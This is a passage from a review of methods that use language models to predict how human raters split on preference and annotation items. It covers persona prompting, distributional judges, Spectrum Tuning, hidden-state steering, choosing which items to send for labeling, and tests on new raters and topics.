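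One test outside labeling suggests that this lack of variation is widespread, though newer and larger models may do better. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a task in which people list words that start with a given letter. Many models produced a plausible average number of words, but none varied as much as people did, even when models were combined. One likely reason is that all the people a model simulates share that model's knowledge. Pools that combine several models, like AlpacaFarm's, only partly avoid this.

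### Persona labels beside human labels

Persona labels may still be useful as a supplement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents DEM-MoE, a model that predicts individual raters' scores. It uses the text, the rater's identity and the rater's demographics to select which of its specialist subnetworks make the prediction. Trained only on human labels, it was the most accurate of the methods tested for every demographic group on a large toxicity dataset. Jury Learning was often second best on the other datasets but did much worse on the toxicity dataset.

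The researchers then had four language models label texts as various personas. For offensiveness, toxicity and the DICES safety ratings, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, came closer to individual raters' labels than always guessing the average rating did. Guessing the average was closer for politeness and doctor-patient conversations.

Adding these synthetic labels to the human ones made DEM-MoE more accurate on offensiveness and safety, but not on politeness or the doctor-patient conversations. Xu and colleagues think judgments about doctors depend heavily on a patient's own experience. Randomly chosen personas helped more than personas selected to include different viewpoints, so some of the benefit may have come from more training data rather than from the viewpoints. The study measured the error for each rater, so it doesn't show whether the predicted splits between raters became more accurate.

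### Learning from a person's own judgments

Developers can also describe a rater by past decisions instead of demographics. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared chatbot answers from Anthropic's 2022 data and could choose A, B or neutral. The annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained their choices aloud. An AI judge first predicted whether a given annotator had a preference, then which answer that person preferred. At each step, it received up to eight examples of that person's judgments.

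In the best setup, with eight examples and the spoken reasons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 48.2 to 58.1 percent on harmlessness and from 50.0 to 55.8 percent on helpfulness. The average gains over all 64 setups were only 2.8 and 1.4 points. Examples from a different annotator worked less well, so some of the gain was specific to the person. Records of clicks and reading time often made the predictions worse.

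Annotators departed from the majority in about a fifth of cases, which are the most relevant ones for preserving disagreement. A judge that always gives the majority label gets all of these wrong. PersonaJudge matched the annotator's actual label in about 36 percent of them, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among three options. It also did not clearly beat always predicting each person's most frequent label. It was least accurate for people who often disagreed with the others, whose votes a majority label already discards.

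When Chen and colleagues prompted two small models with 50 past examples from one annotator, the models' imitation of that person was also limited and unstable. Training a separate copy of a model for each annotator, using that person's labels and explanations, worked better. Contrasting the person's responses with other annotators' responses to the same items improved the imitation further.

### How much human data each method needs

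| Method | Human data in the study | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | None, except to check the results | A group's or person's label |
| Correction by group | 200 ratings per task | A group's average over many texts |
| PersonaJudge | Up to 8 explained judgments per step, from a pool of 40 per person | One person's choice |
| DEM-MoE | About 7,600 to 538,000 ratings per dataset | One person's rating |

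Jury Learning also needs a dataset with many individual labels. The methods that need more data take less human effort per item as their use grows, since a model of a hundred raters can label any number of new texts. With PersonaJudge, a pool of a hundred people would require 4,000 explained judgments at the study's rate of 40 each. The same effort would give 40 items a hundred human labels each.

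A developer can use persona prompts without human data, but can't tell whether the prompts help without labels from the groups they imitate. The 200 ratings in the correction method are enough to reveal a large error in a group's average, but they are spread across many texts, so they can't show how people split on any one text.

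## AI labelers that output a distribution of judgments

A distributional labeler is a model that predicts how a group of people would split on a question, for example 70 percent for answer A and 30 percent for B, instead of simulating raters one at a time. It has to predict only how many people would dissent, so it matters less that individual raters' judgments are hard to predict from their demographics. Developers can read the split from the model's token probabilities, ask it the same question many times and count the answers, or ask it for percentages. They can also train it on human splits.

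### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Collecting token probabilities takes almost no extra compute, and they contain information that a written verdict leaves out. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5. It gives the first a 60 percent chance of a 4 and a 40 percent chance of a 3, and the second a 60 percent chance of a 4 and a 40 percent chance of a 5. Its written score is 4 for both, but the averages are 3.6 and 4.4. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares using the most likely score with using the average. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that the average usually tracked human scores better than the most likely score did. But they also tried five scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each worked best for at least one combination of model and dataset, so the probabilities depend partly on the scale the developer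 chooses.

Token probabilities describe the model's own choice, and preference-tuned models tend to put most of the probability on one option. They are also harder to use when answers are longer than one token. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that one distribution over 300 airport codes would take 300 to 900 model runs. Most companies that sell access to models also reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

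Asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers avoids that problem, but it takes thousands of runs to estimate how often people give rare answers. In the airport test, asking for one destination at a time kept producing the same few. A single request for percentages produced 34 or 35 destinations, but a longer list doesn't necessarily match real travelers better.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a cheaper variant, in which the model is asked for 30 answers at once as a string of digits. Even 30 independent answers from a population split 70/30 would typically miss the true share by 8 percentage points, and these answers aren't independent, because the model generates each digit with the earlier ones in its context.

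### Stated percentages

Asking a model for percentages works with any model and usually matches human answers best. Ni and colleagues also found this when they compared asking for percentages with collecting repeated answers. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested three open models on the World Values Survey, asking each to answer as a typical person from one of 66 countries and regions.

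| | Match with people (1 is perfect) | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 0.77 |
| Stated percentages | 0.84 to 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| Token probabilities | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.51 |

The stated splits were slightly too even, and the token probabilities were far too concentrated. The two methods were about equally good at identifying people's most common answer, but their top answers differed on 37 percent of questions. If the same happened with preference pairs, a developer who trained on the stated split would often reward a different answer than one who trained on the model's verdict.

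A model can also score well without much knowledge if it forecasts an even spread of answers. Judged by the percentages it stated, one model's match with Mongolia was the second best of the 66, although it had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread nearly evenly over the options, so any even forecast would have matched them well.

Liu and colleagues then mixed the two distributions to keep the model's actual top answer. Across six models and three datasets, the share of questions with the same top answer rose from 72 to 96 percent, but the distance from the human split also rose, from 29 to 34 percent. The mixture helps describe how a model will behave, but a developer who wants to predict people's answers would do better with the stated percentages alone.

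The numbers that models state are also coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence was mostly a multiple of 5 and mostly between 80 and 100 percent. That work was about confidence in an answer, but models may also round when they predict how human raters would split.

*SimBench* measures accuracy more broadly, scoring models on 20 datasets, with 100 for a perfect match and 0 for giving every option the same share. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below 0. Scores rose with model size and correlated strongly with scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning, so models from late 2026 may do considerably better.

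### Spectrum Tuning

A developer can instead train a model on data that show how people's answers vary. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including surveys, ratings, chatbot preferences and draws from random number generators. Each training example gives a description of the task, then a series of questions and answers, often all from one person. The model predicts the first answer from the description alone, so it has to spread its probability over what different people might say. For later answers, it can also use the person's earlier ones.

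Training uses the ordinary next-token objective, computed only on the answers, and makes one pass through the data. As in pretraining, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares of people who gave each answer. Repeated passes could lead the model to memorize particular answers instead of learning how common they are.

The researchers trained base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 39,000 examples. They then compared these models with the original base and instruction-tuned versions on seven datasets from sources not used in training. Six contain human answers, and the seventh is a synthetic task about random draws from an urn.

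On all six human datasets, every instruction-tuned model was further from the target distribution than its base version. Sorensen and colleagues report the same for the urn task, but in their figures one instruction-tuned model, Llama, did better there than its base version. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.083 for base models, 0.228 for instruction-tuned models and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equally well in 10 and worse in one.

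Most of the difference between 0.228 and 0.069 therefore comes from starting with a base model. Spectrum tuning had a clearer effect on whether the models stuck to the available options, raising the share of probability they gave to valid answers from about half to more than 90 percent. The divergence scores don't reflect this improvement because the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the valid answers before comparing them.

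The comparison also uses token probabilities for every model, a weak method for instruction-tuned models. Asking those models to state percentages would probably have narrowed the difference.

In one test task, which resembles preference labeling, the models predicted which chatbot answer a particular user preferred, given some of that user's earlier choices. Spectrum Tuning improved the probabilities of all three base models, but hardly changed how often two of them picked the preferred answer, and raised Llama's accuracy only from 36 to 39 percent. The instruction-tuned Gemma was right more often than the Spectrum-tuned one (45 versus 39 percent), while the instruction-tuned Qwen was right less often than its Spectrum-tuned version (46 versus 51 percent).

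### Training a judge on votes instead of majority labels

In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (conference title *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges in two ways on the same items. One judge learned the raters' most common label, and the other learned the full split of labels. The second judge's training objective is mainly the KL divergence between its token probabilities and the human split, with a small weight on the majority label to keep training stable. Because a few votes give only a rough estimate of the population's split, each training step also shifts the target slightly in whichever direction the judge fits worst.

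The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on new items from four datasets. Lower divergence is better, and accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's top label matched the raters' most common label.

| Dataset | Divergence: untrained | Divergence: majority labels | Divergence: full splits | Accuracy: majority labels | Accuracy: full splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
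| MNLI | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| SummEval (summaries) | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 63.0% | 63.6% |

The two judges are almost equally accurate, so a developer who checked only their agreement with the majority would see no reason to keep the individual votes. But on SNLI and MNLI, training on majority labels more than doubled the judge's distance from the human split. The gain from training on the individual votes was smallest on MT-Bench, where some items have only one rater and so no split to learn. Chen and colleagues list the shortage of datasets with several labels per item as a limitation of their method.

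### Human-Residual Steering

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, adjust a judge's predictions without changing the judge itself. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, to the next. The method adds a correction to the hidden state at one layer:

h′ = h + αVa(x).

Here h is the original hidden state for item x. V contains a few learned directions, usually eight, and a(x) gives the amount of each direction to add. A linear function computes a(x) from the hidden state and the judge's initial scores for the rating options, and α sets the overall strength. The remaining layers then run as usual and produce a new distribution over the ratings. Training adjusts only V and the linear function, so that the new distribution fits individual people's ratings.

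The researchers first checked whether a correction at one layer could be enough. For each test item, they calculated the correction that would best reproduce its human ratings. These corrections reduced the average Jensen-Shannon distance from 0.565 to 0.179 for Qwen2.5 7B. The lower figure is a limit on what the method might achieve, because a new item has no human ratings from which to calculate the correction.

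Lyu and colleagues then trained a separate correction for each of 14 benchmarks. The smallest training sets had about 650 ratings (216 items with three raters each), and the largest had about 90,000 (about 18,000 items with five raters each). The corrections reduced the average distance on new items from 0.565 to 0.352. A correction that used only the judge's output probabilities reduced it to 0.377, almost 90 percent of the full improvement. They also rebuilt the training method from *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, which reduced the distance to 0.338 but trained 88 times as many parameters.

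A judge could make some of these gains without knowing which items divide people. On SummEval's consistency ratings, for example, the output correction cut the distance from 0.772 to 0.209. About 85 percent of the expert scores are 5s, so a judge could achieve much of that reduction by learning that most scores are 5s.

The steered judge can also make estimates from a small human sample more precise. On two datasets of chatbot answers, the researchers combined its predictions with human labels for 10 percent of the items to estimate averages for the whole set. The estimates were as precise as if the human sample had been 38 to 39 percent larger. The unadjusted judge gave little benefit and sometimes made the estimates less precise. However, the method requires access to the model's internal layers, so developers can't use it with models they can reach only through a company's API.

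### Correcting forecasts with a few known splits

Kambhatla and colleagues correct a model's answer shares with a formula fitted to human data, and the correction also works with closed models. It improved the match with human answers in 95 percent of their settings, by 16.3 percent on average. It also made the choice between counting a model's answers and asking it to state percentages less important. When the prompt named no group, the average score rose from 64.0 to 84.6 out of 100 for counted answers and from 80.1 to 85.1 for stated percentages.

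Between one and ten examples were usually enough to fit the formula. But each example is the distribution of a whole group's answers to one survey question, so ten examples can represent thousands of individual answers. The correction helped some groups and hurt others. The average score for southern Africa rose from 74.4 to 85.9, while the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6.

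The results on the World Values Survey suggest that the formula's output sometimes did not depend on the model's forecast. When the prompts named no group, nine of 15 combinations of model and method had the same corrected score, 80.3. That would happen if the formula produced the same split for every question, such as equal shares for all options. The corrected forecasts would then contain no information about which questions divide people.

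### From a forecast to a training label

A developer could use a 70/30 forecast directly as a soft label. If the forecast is right, the fitted reward gap is 0.85, the same as if the model were fitted to the individual human votes.

The labeler could also draw a single label at random, choosing A with a probability of 0.7 if it forecasts that 70% of raters would choose A. Like collecting one human label per pair, this preserves the split only across many similar pairs, but it works with training software that accepts only one choice per pair. Storing the forecast with the label would show which pairs were contested.

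Neither method corrects a wrong forecast. When people split 70/30, a labeler that is off by 20 points could report 50/50, for a gap of 0, or 90/10, for a gap of 2.20. Ni and colleagues measured average errors of at least 20 points for large models on pairs of chatbot answers that divided raters. Forecasts that are too even also make settled items look contested. If everyone prefers A but the labeler predicts 85 percent, the gap is only 1.73.

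None of the studies of distributional labelers described here trained an assistant on predicted splits among human raters, so they don't show whether more accurate predictions would lead to a better assistant. Constitutional AI did train an assistant on soft labels, but those represented the labeler's own uncertainty.

### Deciding which items people should label

The developer can also use the forecast to choose which items to send to human raters, and the best choice depends on what the developer wants from them. If a person has to decide how an assistant should handle contested questions, the developer should send the items whose predicted splits are closest to even. If the aim is to estimate splits more accurately, labeling some of those items wastes money. A 50/50 prediction may reflect good evidence that people are evenly divided or little evidence about what they think, and more labels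 improve the estimate only in the second case.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two cases by treating the judge's forecast as a small number of human labels. Suppose the judge forecasts a 70/30 split between A and B, and this counts as five labels, 3.5 for A and 1.5 for B. If three people then label the item and all choose B, the totals become 3.5 and 4.5, and the estimated share for A falls to 44 percent. Each further label would change the estimate less. The method uses labels the developer already has to estimate how many labels a forecast should count as, then sends people the items on which a new label should be most informative.

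Lail tested this with GPT-5.6-terra on the natural language inference items in ChaosNLI, where each item started with zero to ten known labels. The table shows how much error each rule removed when used to choose a tenth of the items for further labeling.

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Least certain estimate of the split | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
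| Most even forecast | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

The new rule removed 83 percent more error than choosing the items with the most even forecasts, but only slightly more than choosing the items with the fewest labels, and that second difference was well within chance. The fitted weights were nearly the same for every item, about five labels each, so the rule mostly followed the label counts. In a new dataset with no human labels, it would have little basis for choosing among items unless the judge's reliability varied between them in a way the method could detect. The version Lail had planned as the main test removed 12.7 units of error, and its advantage over choosing the most even forecasts was inconclusive.

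The judge's stated confidence was not a useful guide to its accuracy. It averaged 90 out of 100, although the forecasts were almost three times as far from the human splits as two halves of the raters were from each other. In a second test, the judge predicted the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. It stated 91 percent confidence when the description gave no useful information and 15 percent when the description nearly revealed the answer.

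### New raters, new topics and later years

A model trained on past disagreements among raters has learned how those raters judged specific material. The raters, the material or prevailing opinions may change, and the model needs to be tested separately for each of these changes.

The steering study partly tested whether the judge's training carries over to new people. For ChaosNLI, the researchers trained on items with five labels each from the original SNLI and MNLI, then tested on other items labeled by 100 newly recruited raters. The judge's distance from the human split fell from 0.371 to 0.198, so what it had learned did carry over to the new raters. That distance was still about three times the distance between two panels of 100 people, and the test used the same task and type of text as the training.

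New material was harder for the methods when Lyu and colleagues trained each one on one benchmark with a five-point scale and tested it on others. The table shows each method's average error, compared with 1.096 for the unadjusted judge.

| Method | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the output probabilities | 0.489 | 0.732 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.473 | 0.850 |
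| Training the judge on human splits | 0.450 | 0.786 |

All three methods still improved on the unadjusted judge, but their ranking changed, and the simplest one transferred best. Transfer depended heavily on how similar the two sets of ratings were. A correction trained on ratings of summaries' fluency worked almost perfectly for ratings of their consistency, probably because most scores are 5s in both cases. Corrections trained on chatbot data made several of the summary ratings worse.

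Kambhatla and colleagues fitted their formula to two surveys and applied it to a third. It improved the match in 86 to 93 percent of settings, depending on which survey they left out, though it helped less than a formula fitted to the left-out survey itself. This is weak evidence that the formula captured anything specific about people's opinions, because a formula that evens out every forecast would also help an overconfident model on a new survey.

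Chen and colleagues tested robustness in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* by randomly changing the human splits in their test data, without using new people. The judge's error rose only slightly. Real changes in opinion are rarely random, because they tend to shift many related items in the same direction. None of these studies trained a labeler on one year's raters and tested it on a later year's. Kambhatla and colleagues warn that survey data go out of date, but leave the question of when a correction needs refitting to future work.

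A developer can check for such changes with a small number of new labels if at least two people label each item. Suppose a labeler predicts 70 percent for answer A on each of 200 new pairs. One new label per pair can show whether raters choose A about 70 percent of the time overall, but the result would be the same if raters were unanimous for A on half the pairs and chose A 40 percent of the time on the other half. Two labels per pair can distinguish these cases, because the two raters would agree on 58 percent of the pairs if each pair really split 70/30, and on 76 percent if the pairs were mixed.
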